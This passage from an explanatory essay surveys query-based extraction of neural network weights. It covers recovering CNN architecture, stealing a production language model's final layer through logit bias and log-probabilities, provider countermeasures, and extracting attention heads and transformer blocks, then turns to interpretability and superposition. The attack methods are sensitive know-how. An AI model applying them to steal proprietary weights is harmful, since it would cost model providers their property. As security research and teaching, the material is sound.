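Existing attacks recover such rows from bends, each row up to an unknown factor. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, noticed that the rows also reveal the layer's architecture. The block of non-zero weights is three places long, so the kernel has three weights. The smallest shift between two blocks is one place, so the kernel moves one place at a time. Padding, which surrounds the input with extra zeros, cuts off some blocks at the edges. Each kernel produces blocks with its own ratios between weights, so counting the different sets of ratios gives the number of kernels.

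Many of these networks follow the convolution with pooling, which combines neighbouring results into one. Max pooling keeps only the largest result, so it adds a new kind of bend where two positions tie for the largest. The weights recovered at such a bend are the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel. For positions 1 and 2 in the table, they are 2, −3, 4, −3, 0, 0. The largest shift between two such copies reveals how many neighbours the layer pools. Average pooling adds no bends, but it leaves runs of equal values in the weights recovered for the next layer.

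Rejewski's equations contained a similar repetition, with the right-hand rotor's wiring N appearing at successive shifts as PNP⁻¹, P²NP⁻² and so on. A kernel also applies the same weights at each new position as it moves along an image, though an image has edges and a rotor's contacts form a circle. Rejewski knew the shifts from the machine's design and used them to find the wiring. Liu and colleagues instead start with weights that an attack has already recovered and use them to find the shifts and the rest of the design.

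They tested the method on a network with three convolutional layers that differed in kernel size, stride, padding, number of kernels and pooling. Using 700 bends per layer, they recovered all of these details correctly. They also recovered the architecture of smaller networks from previous studies, both from numerical outputs and from labels alone. Fully extracting one of these networks from numerical outputs took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Recovering the architecture used about 214,000 of those queries, all of which the attack needed anyway to find the weights.

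The method still requires 64-bit arithmetic and ReLU. The attacker must also assume that the network consists of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, much as Tutte assumed that the Lorenz machine had wheels.

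## 2024–2026: What deployed language models reveal through their interfaces

None of the attacks on ReLU networks works on a commercial language model, because its users can enter only tokens and can't change an input number slightly to look for a bend. In March 2024, two groups showed that the last layer of such a model can still leak. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars.

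### Many scores from a few numbers

A transformer turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the hidden size. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, to produce one score, or logit, per token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden size. The largest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192.

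Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. For the first prompt in the table below, the hidden vector is (1, 2), so "mat" scores −1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 7. The hidden vectors for the other two prompts are (4, 1) and (6, 5).

| Token | Row of W | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| cat | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
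| sat | 1, 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| on | 2, 3 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| mat | −1, 4 | 7 | 0 | 14 |

An investigator sees only the three columns of scores. The second is not a multiple of the first, but the third is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every hidden vector is a combination of (1, 2) and (4, 1). The number of independent columns, called the rank, is therefore two, the same as the hidden size.

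The investigator needs more prompts than the hidden size, because until then every new column looks independent. Rounding errors in real outputs also prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the singular values of the collected scores, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. They tested six open models with up to 65 billion parameters, and the estimate was off by at most one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

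### Recovering the matrix up to a change of coordinates

The investigator can use the first two columns of scores as her own version of W. Its rows are (1, 4), (2, 1), (3, 5), (8, 11) and (7, 0). If she takes the three hidden vectors to be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), this matrix reproduces all the scores.

Her matrix equals WG, where G is the two-by-two matrix with columns (1, 2) and (4, 1), and her hidden vectors equal G⁻¹h, where h is the true hidden vector. Since (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh, the two changes cancel for every prompt. The same happens for any other invertible G, so she can't tell from the scores alone which version is the original. Similarly, in Enigma, a change to the left-hand rotor's wiring can be cancelled by a matching change to the reflector's, as long as that rotor stands still.

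Information from outside the scores might show which version of the matrix is the real one. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues point out that only one version would then consist of permitted values. Finding that version is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

### Rebuilding the scores

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned every token's score. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, a number that the system adds to a chosen token's score before calculating the probabilities.

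A token's log-probability is its score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that response. Suppose the likeliest token scores 10 and a rare token scores 3. If the investigator adds a bias of 20 to the rare token, its score becomes 23, and the interface returns log-probabilities of almost exactly −13 for the likeliest token and 0 for the rare one. The rare token is 13 ahead with the bias, so it must be 7 behind without it. She learns only the difference between the scores, which is enough for the rank test.

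One query can compare four tokens with the likeliest one, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An investigator who wants only the hidden size can use a subset of tokens slightly larger than that size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who discovered the leak independently, describe another way to reduce the number of queries in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In the toy model, the scores of "the" and "cat" determine the other three. Similarly, once an investigator has enough full lists of scores from a model with a hidden size of 4,096, she can work out each further list from about 800 queries.

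Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

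OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the matrix only from ada and babbage. With the best choice of G, the typical error in a weight was at most 0.0007.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, as most known models of that width do. This second guess relies on designers' habits, because the rank gives only the model's width, not its number of layers.

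The final matrix is also a small part of a large model, with 32,000 × 8,192 weights in the largest LLaMA model, about 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because their method needs a purely linear step and the earlier layers are nonlinear.

### How the providers responded

The researchers built a working attack in November 2023 and warned the affected companies in December, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

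The restriction made the attack roughly ten times more expensive but did not prevent it. An investigator who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that one instead. The bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top score. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

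A provider can also fake the hidden size by altering the model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the final matrix of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise weak enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. The rank test then gave a hidden size of 1,024 instead of the true 768.

### Recognising a model by its outputs

The score lists of the toy model all lie in one plane within a five-dimensional space, and a model with a different W would almost certainly have a different plane. Finlayson and colleagues used this as a signature. They found that a list of scores from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model matched that checkpoint's signature but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. The signature can also help identify what a provider has changed. If the scores for a prompt change but stay in the same plane, the provider has not changed the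 final matrix and may have altered a hidden instruction or an earlier layer.

However, anyone who has collected enough lists to find the plane can invent new lists that lie in it. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) proposed a signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length shortly before the final matrix, a step that the toy model leaves out. With a hidden size of two, the rescaled vectors lie on a circle, which the final layer stretches into an ellipse. Checking whether a list of scores lies on a known ellipse is easy, but finding an unknown ellipse is hard. They estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and that the calculation for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years with their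 implementation.

The ellipse also reduces the ambiguity in W. A general G would turn the circle of hidden vectors into an ellipse, so G can only be a rotation or reflection. The scores therefore determine more about the matrix than the less demanding method recovers, but recovering the rest is impractical for large models.

The order of the tokens can serve as a signature even without their scores. Five tokens can be put in 120 orders, but the toy model can produce only 20 of them. As its hidden vector turns through a full circle, each of the ten pairs of tokens changes places twice, and each change gives a new order. Real models can produce only a tiny share of all orders. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues proved in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) that finding a matrix that allows a given set of orders is NP-hard. This result concerns the worst case, and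 nobody knows how hard typical cases are.

In a small experiment, three of five attempts to fit a new matrix to 48 rankings from a hidden one succeeded. None of the three matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original, so they matched the data without being good copies. Full rankings can still leak a rough version of the final matrix. When scores vary regularly enough, how often two tokens rise and fall together in the rankings shows how similar their rows in the matrix are. Finlayson and colleagues used this to recover an approximate matrix for a small Pythia model. It was far too inaccurate to reproduce the model's ranking signature, but the result shows that hiding the probabilities does not fully protect the weights.

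### What the interfaces expose in late 2026

OpenAI still documents both options that the 2024 attack used. *Create chat completion*, a reference page that covers its GPT-6 models, lists log-probabilities for up to 20 top tokens and logit biases from −100 to 100. The page does not state whether one request can combine the two, and it notes that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did return log-probabilities, but only with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI, users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If these models also return log-probabilities only with reasoning off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return none.

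Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists log-probabilities and logit biases as ignored, so users of this route get only text. Google Cloud documents an option that returns the top log-probabilities for each token, but a user on Google's forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models don't return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

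A list of the top 20 tokens is not enough for the rank test. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the investigator needs scores for more than 4,096 tokens, and they must be the same tokens for every prompt, whereas the top 20 change from prompt to prompt. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to rebuild the full list of scores without a logit bias. If a model still accepts a bias, the slower attack that uses only the chosen token may work. Twenty tokens are also too few for the ranking signature to distinguish closely related models. To tell Olmo 3 8B from a further-trained version, Finlayson and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens in the ranking they tested.

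Even a short list of a model's top scores can reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the top 20 scores could predict, more accurately than chance, details of an input that the question had not asked about. Predicting these details does not help anyone recover the model's weights.

### Copying behaviour without finding the parts

Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, so it needs only text. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing. The first is fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original for every input, and the second is accuracy, where it only performs about as well on some set of tasks. Extraction aims at fidelity, while distillation usually aims at accuracy and can produce a model with a completely different architecture.

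In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, and six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, mostly worked solutions. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, the model solved only 47 per cent.

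The smaller model had acquired much of R1's skill from text, without anyone having to identify any part of R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters and a hidden size of 7,168, while the Qwen model has a hidden size of 5,120. The rank test on the distilled model would therefore give Qwen's hidden size, not R1's.

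## 2026: Recovering attention heads by repeating a token

The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models stopped at the final matrix because the layers before it are nonlinear. Part of that nonlinearity comes from attention, which is smooth and so has no sharp bends for an attacker to find. During 2026 researchers still worked out how to recover attention weights from queries, and by December one group had recovered complete transformer blocks with up to about a million parameters. All the targets were small models the researchers had built themselves, and the attacks used inputs and outputs that commercial interfaces do not offer.

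### One head and two tokens

An attention head receives a sequence of tokens, each in the form of a vector, which is a list of d numbers. It returns a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on how each token relates to the last one. Let x₁ to x_N be the vectors and q the last of them. In the simplified head that Bhattamishra and colleagues studied in January 2026, the output is a single number:

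f = a₁(x₁·v) + … + a_N(x_N·v), where aᵢ = exp(xᵢ·Wq) / [exp(x₁·Wq) + … + exp(x_N·Wq)]

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The vector v turns each token into a value, and the d × d matrix W gives each token a score, xᵢ·Wq. Softmax uses exponentials to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Real transformers store W as a product of two smaller matrices, and v also combines two stored parts. The output depends only on the combined W and v, so queries can't reveal the separate parts, and the goal of extraction is to recover W and v.

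If the sequence has only one token, its attention weight is 1 whatever W is, and the output is x·v. Submitting (1, 0, 0, …), then (0, 1, 0, …) and so on reveals v one entry at a time, in d queries.

Two-token queries then reveal W. Suppose d = 2 and the one-token queries have shown that v = (2, 1). The investigator enters (1, 1) followed by (0, 1). The values of these tokens are 3 and 1, and the head returns 2.5. This is three-quarters of the way from 1 to 3, so the first token has a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. The tokens differ by (1, 0), so the difference in scores is the entry of W in the first row and second column.

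With two tokens, the first token's weight is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the first token's score minus the second's. Each value of the sigmoid comes from only one t, so the investigator can always recover t from the weight. Each query then gives a linear equation for one column of W, and d such equations determine the column. Recovering the whole head takes d² + d queries, which equals the number of unknown entries in W and v. In typical models, W is the product of two narrow matrices, so far fewer numbers determine it than it has entries. For a width of 4,096 and a head dimension of 128, W has 16.8 million entries, but about a million numbers determine it. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave a second method whose number of queries grows in proportion to the head dimension times the width, instead of the square of the width.

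Undoing the sigmoid can greatly magnify small errors in the outputs. A weight of 0.9999 means a score difference of 9.2, while 0.99999 means 11.5. The investigator can avoid this problem by scaling down the inputs until the weights stay between about 0.38 and 0.62, where the curve is nearly straight. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, she needs to know only whether the output is positive. She then changes the input gradually to find where the sign flips, although this gives her only the direction of v and not its length.

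Bhattamishra and colleagues also handled a head followed by a ReLU network without added constants. Changing the sign of every token leaves all the scores the same, because both xᵢ and q change sign, but it changes the sign of the head's output. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the second response from the first removes the ReLU, so two queries take the place of one query to the head alone.

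### Several heads at once

A transformer layer has several heads, each with its own W and v, and adds up their outputs. A two-token query therefore returns a sum of several sigmoids, and one number is not enough to separate them. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that some of the weights are not identifiable. If two heads have the same W, their attention weights match on every input, so the output depends only on the sum of their v's. For example, a pair of heads with v = (2, 0) and (0, 1) is indistinguishable from a pair with (1, 1) and (1, 0). They also showed that the heads are identifiable if the input directions each head responds to are at right angles to those of every other head, but left the general case open.

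In August Kim and Kim solved most of the general case by entering the same token many times. They take a sequence that begins with q + u and continues with m copies of q, where q and u are vectors of their choice. In head h, every copy of q has the same score. The first token's score is higher by u·W_h q, so its exponential is larger by a factor r_h = exp(u·W_h q), and its share of the total weight is r_h/(m + r_h). Its value is higher than that of q by c_h = u·v_h. Compared with entering q alone, the whole layer's output therefore changes by

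R(m) = Σ c_h r_h/(m + r_h),

with one term for each head. (R stands for the response here, not for the reflector.) Each extra copy of q dilutes the first token, but does so more slowly in heads where r_h is large, and these different rates make it possible to tell the heads apart.

Suppose there are two heads with r = 1 and 3 and c = 2 and 1. The investigator sees only the last column:

| Copies of q | Head 1: 2/(m + 1) | Head 2: 3/(m + 3) | Response R(m) |
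|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 1.267 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.829 |

She knows that two fractions of this kind add up to something of the form (p₁m + p₀)/(m² + q₁m + q₀). Multiplying out gives one linear equation for each m, and the four exact responses determine the four unknowns:

R(m) = (5m + 9)/(m² + 4m + 3)

The denominator factors into (m + 1)(m + 3), so the formula has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at m = −1 and m = −3. A token can't be entered a negative number of times, but the formula fitted to positive values of m also holds for negative ones, much as Fefferman extended a network's function to complex inputs in his proof. Each pole belongs to one head, and its position gives that head's r, which is 1 or 3 here. To find c, she splits the fraction back into 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3) and divides each numerator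 by the matching r, which gives 2 and 1. With H heads, she needs 2H responses plus the output for q alone.

### Matching the heads

One set of responses gives two numbers for each head, the score difference ln r_h and the value difference c_h. Recovering a whole matrix W_h requires many choices of u and q, and each choice gives the heads in no particular order. Suppose direction u₁ gives score differences of 0 and 1.1, and direction u₂ gives 0.5 and 2.0. The investigator doesn't know whether the head with 0 for u₁ has 0.5 or 2.0 for u₂.

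She can find out by entering the sum u₁ + u₂ as a third direction. Each head's score difference for this direction is the sum of its differences for u₁ and u₂. If the new list is 1.6 and 2.0, then 0 belongs with 2.0 and 1.1 with 0.5, because the other pairing would give 0.5 and 3.1. Kim and Kim match the choices of q in the same way. They draw the directions at random, so a false match has probability zero if the arithmetic is exact. Linear equations then give W_h and v_h for every head.

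The method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, about four per unknown parameter, and the investigator can write them all down before seeing any response. For eight heads (H = 8) and vectors of 64 numbers (d = 64), she recovers 33,280 parameters with 131,057 queries, none longer than 17 tokens. If she knows only an upper limit on the number of heads, she can use that limit as H and find the actual number from the formula that fits.

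Kim and Kim avoid the problem of identical heads by merging all heads with the same W into one, adding up their v's, and dropping the merged head if the sum is zero. They prove that the outputs on three-token sequences are enough to determine everything about the merged heads except their order. Bhattamishra and colleagues' negative result still holds, because it concerns how the combined v is split among heads with the same W, which never affects the output. Rejewski likewise could only narrow the right-hand rotor down to 26 equivalent versions.

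Rejewski's attack also relied on repetition. His six equations contained the same rotor wiring at six known positions, just as the 2H responses contain the same r's and c's at 2H known values of m. Both methods also produce pieces that the investigator must match. Rejewski had to guess at lazily chosen message keys to align his cycles, whereas Kim and Kim can match their pieces by entering u₁ + u₂ and observing the response.

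Each Enigma output is one of 26 letters, so it carries little information but has no rounding error. A model's real-valued output can combine the contributions of every head in one number, but the investigator can separate them only if the number has enough correct digits.

### How many digits the method needs

In the two-head example, replacing the exact fractions with the table's rounded responses, 1.267 and 0.829, changes the solutions for r from 1 and 3 to about 1.3 and 5.5. The two heads' contributions fade so similarly that small errors in their sum cause large errors in the estimate of each.

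Kim and Kim tested the method first with outputs accurate to 180 digits. It recovered every head in every run, in layers with up to 132,096 parameters, and the errors were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They then rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits, and kept all their own calculations at high precision. They counted a run as successful if the total error in each head's weights was below 0.01:

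| Numbers per token | Heads | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

Calculating more carefully after the rounding can't help this method, because the rounding removes digits it needs. When the output errors are small enough, the error in the weights is proportional to them, but in Kim and Kim's tests the ratio between the two varied by more than eight orders of magnitude from case to case. This ratio has no general upper limit, because two heads can be arbitrarily similar without being identical.

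The failures don't rule out other attacks on several heads using 64-bit outputs. Also in August, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* that they had extracted six heads, with eight numbers per token, to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹ in a finite-precision experiment. Their method also recovers merged heads by repeating tokens. They extended the single-head attack to ReLU networks with added constants, which reversing every sign can't handle alone.

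### A complete transformer block

A transformer block first rescales each token's vector to a nearly fixed length, then applies the attention heads and adds the last token's original vector to their result. It passes a rescaled copy of this sum through a feed-forward network and adds the network's output to the sum. For an attacker who sees only the final result, every number combines the effects of several unknown parts.

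In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, dated 3 December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recover all of these parts by choosing inputs that simplify one part at a time. Their attacker knows the architecture but none of the weights. She can enter any vectors up to a size limit and receives the block's output vector for the last token. The feed-forward network uses either ReLU or SwiGLU, a smooth alternative common in recent language models.

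The attacker first sets the last token to zero. The scores xᵢ·Wq are then zero in every head, so each head gives all tokens equal weight, and the heads together act as a single matrix, the sum of their value matrices. If the feed-forward network uses ReLU, she enters several copies of one token followed by zeros and varies the number of copies. The attention output grows in proportion to that number, while the network's contribution hardly changes, because the block rescales the network's input to nearly the same length each time. The growth in the output therefore reveals the summed matrix. If the network uses SwiGLU, she compares the responses to a very small token and its negative, cancelling most of the network's contribution.

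Next, the attacker enters single tokens. Every head gives a lone token a weight of 1, so she can calculate the heads' contribution from the summed matrix. This gives her the exact input to the feed-forward network, and she finds its output by subtracting the known part of the block's output. The tiny steps used in earlier ReLU attacks would fail here because of 16-bit rounding, so Zheng and colleagues instead train a network twice as wide on these input-output pairs. A copy that matches a ReLU network exactly must bend wherever the original bends. The attacker can therefore merge neurons that share a bend, discard those that add none, and start from the remaining neurons to recover the original weights. For SwiGLU, which has no bends, she uses the curvature of the trained copy.

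Once she knows the feed-forward network, she can work backwards from the block's output to the combined output of the heads. To separate the heads, Zheng and colleagues avoid poles, which they consider numerically fragile. They use seven-token sequences made of three symmetric pairs around q, followed by q itself, and estimate how the output changes as q moves. These rates of change form a matrix with three factors:

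J(q) = T′ D(q) V

T′ and V hold the heads' unknown weights along one direction and stay the same for every q. Only D(q), a diagonal matrix with one entry per head, depends on q. The attacker reduces J(q) to a square matrix with one row and one column per head, then multiplies it by the inverse of the reduced matrix at a reference point. The unknown left factor cancels, leaving R⁻¹ΔR, where Δ is diagonal and R is the reduced form of V.

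The result is a conjugation, as in Rejewski's equations, and the attacker gets it similarly, by multiplying expressions so that a shared unknown cancels. Conjugating a matrix preserves its eigenvalues, just as conjugating a permutation preserves its cycle lengths. Here the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of Δ. The attacker finds one R that works for many values of q at once, which gives a direction for each head. The attacker then uses two-token queries to recover the rest of each head's weights, and finally adjusts all the recovered parts to fit the outputs of the complete block.

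Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on blocks of five sizes, and every run succeeded. For each number format, the following table compares the largest relative error in the output with the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent. The last format, bfloat16, also uses 16 bits but gives up some accuracy for a wider range.

| Target's arithmetic | Largest output error | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
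|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| bfloat16 | 0.82% | 0.78% |

The copies are therefore nearly as accurate as the rounded outputs allow. Their weights can be less accurate than their outputs. In bfloat16, the worst ReLU neuron was off by 8.9 per cent. The tests used random vectors in sequences of five tokens, so they don't measure how well the copies match the originals on long inputs.

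The largest block had eight heads, 256 numbers per token and 1,049,088 parameters. At this width the attack took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, compared with about four for Kim and Kim. But each query returns 256 numbers instead of one, so the attacker still receives between 65 and 120 numbers per parameter.

Zheng and colleagues also describe concurrent work from November by Xiaoen Lin and colleagues, who extracted small synthetic multi-layer transformers by scaling the inputs up or down to separate the layers. Lin and colleagues' attacker sees the final vectors for every token in the sequence, not only the last, and the target computes with 128-bit numbers.

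### From synthetic blocks to deployed models

Someone who uses a commercial language model has much less control over its inputs and sees much less of its output than the attacker in Zheng and colleagues' experiments:

| | Attacker on the synthetic block | User of a commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any vectors up to a size limit | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Output | The last token's full vector | Text, sometimes with a few log-probabilities |
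| Depth | One block | Usually dozens of blocks |
| Token positions | No effect on the output | Usually affect the output |
| Architecture | Known | Often secret |
| Weights | Drawn at random | Trained |

A user can easily repeat a word, and in a single attention layer that ignored positions, Kim and Kim's formula would still hold for one token followed by m copies of another. Their matching step would fail, though, because it needs a token whose vector exactly equals a particular sum of other vectors, and a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens is very unlikely to contain one. Zheng and colleagues' method needs a token whose vector is zero and the negative of every token, which such a vocabulary also lacks. Most language models also add information about each token's position, so the copies no longer have the same score. Lin and colleagues allow for position information but assume that the attacker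 knows how the model encodes it.

Deeper models pose a different problem because the second block receives the first block's outputs, which the user can neither choose directly nor observe. Current interfaces usually return too few scores to reconstruct even the last block's output.

Errors also accumulate from block to block, and deployed models are far larger than the test blocks. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 blocks and 175 billion parameters, about 167,000 times as many as the largest block in the experiments. Qaiss and colleagues had the same difficulty when they simulated attacks based on a chip's power consumption. The number of measurements seemed to grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the attack failed at the first layer when they added a realistic amount of electrical noise, which attacks that use queries don't face. They think their techniques are unlikely to scale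 to models such as GPT-3.

Trained weights may also be harder to recover than random ones. Random heads tend to differ clearly from one another, but training could produce heads that are nearly alike, which rounding would make hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues leave blocks from trained language models, position information and several connected blocks to future work.

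## 2017–2026: Why known weights are not a known mechanism

An attacker who overcame all these obstacles would have every weight of a deployed language model but would not yet know what its parts do. Although the weights are as fixed as the wires in a rotor, the network lacks Enigma's designed division into parts with one job each. The network's architecture specifies only which numbers to multiply and add. Training determines what the results stand for, and nothing in ordinary training forces each part to have a single job.

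There may be no short explanation of how a trained network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights that store facts about the world, and many of those facts, such as what people know about balloons, don't follow from any principle. The wiring of Enigma's three rotors and reflector fits in 39 bytes, whereas Lillicrap and Kording say that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 numbers.

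### A chip with every connection known

Two years earlier, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers fully understand. The device was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had already photographed the bare chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, so Jonas and Kording could record every signal and remove any part in the simulation.

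Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Communications of the ACM reports that 186 transistors each stopped only one game when removed. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that some of these are "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and the experiment shows only which of them are needed for a game to start.

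Other methods gave similarly plausible results. Some transistors switched most often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons seem to respond most to certain images. Jonas and Kording knew that the five examples they displayed had no direct connection to brightness. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers.

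The methods did reveal some real structure, including the chip's clock signal. They didn't reveal that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to the part that carries it out, which is what an engineering student learns.

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't mean that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools and theories, will fail to understand the brain. He agreed that more data would not be enough without a theory of what the parts are for. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that three games exercise only part of what the chip can do, and that the removals might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also thought that someone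 who already had the right hypothesis could test it fairly easily. For example, an engineer who knows what an adder looks like can search the wiring for one.

The experiment therefore shows that a complete wiring diagram and unlimited recordings aren't enough for methods that start without such a hypothesis. It can't show how much harder a neural network is to understand, because the chip contains adders that somebody designed.

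### More features than neurons

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as any interpretable property that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a minimal set of connected parts that performs a task. Networks would be easier to read if each neuron encoded one feature, but a network often has more features to represent than neurons.

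One neuron can hold two features if they rarely occur together. Let x₁ be 1 when a text mentions chess and 0 otherwise, define x₂ the same way for rainfall, and let the neuron compute h = x₁ − x₂. A text that mentions only chess gives 1 and a text that mentions only rainfall gives −1, so the next layer can recover x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). A text that mentions both gives 0, and the network loses both features. If each topic occurs independently in 1 per cent of texts, this happens in only 1 in 10,000 texts.

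Storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass five features through two neurons and reconstruct them on the other side. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, in directions that form a regular pentagon:

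| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first neuron responds to every feature, so no single label fits it. A later layer can still pick out feature 1 by subtracting 0.31 from the first neuron's value and applying ReLU, which gives 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others.

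An investigator who doesn't know the features in advance has a harder problem. Suppose the two neurons have values of 0.62 and 0. Feature 1 at a strength of 0.62 would produce these values, but so would features 2 and 5 together at full strength. To choose between these explanations, she has to make an assumption, usually that few features are present at once.

Sparse autoencoders build on this assumption. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) warns that without a known right answer, nobody can verify whether the directions are real features or by-products of the method, and it provides a language model with known units for testing such methods. Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave reason for this concern in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.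 They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that just 30 per cent of the directions were shared. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failure modes.

### Connections that depend on the input

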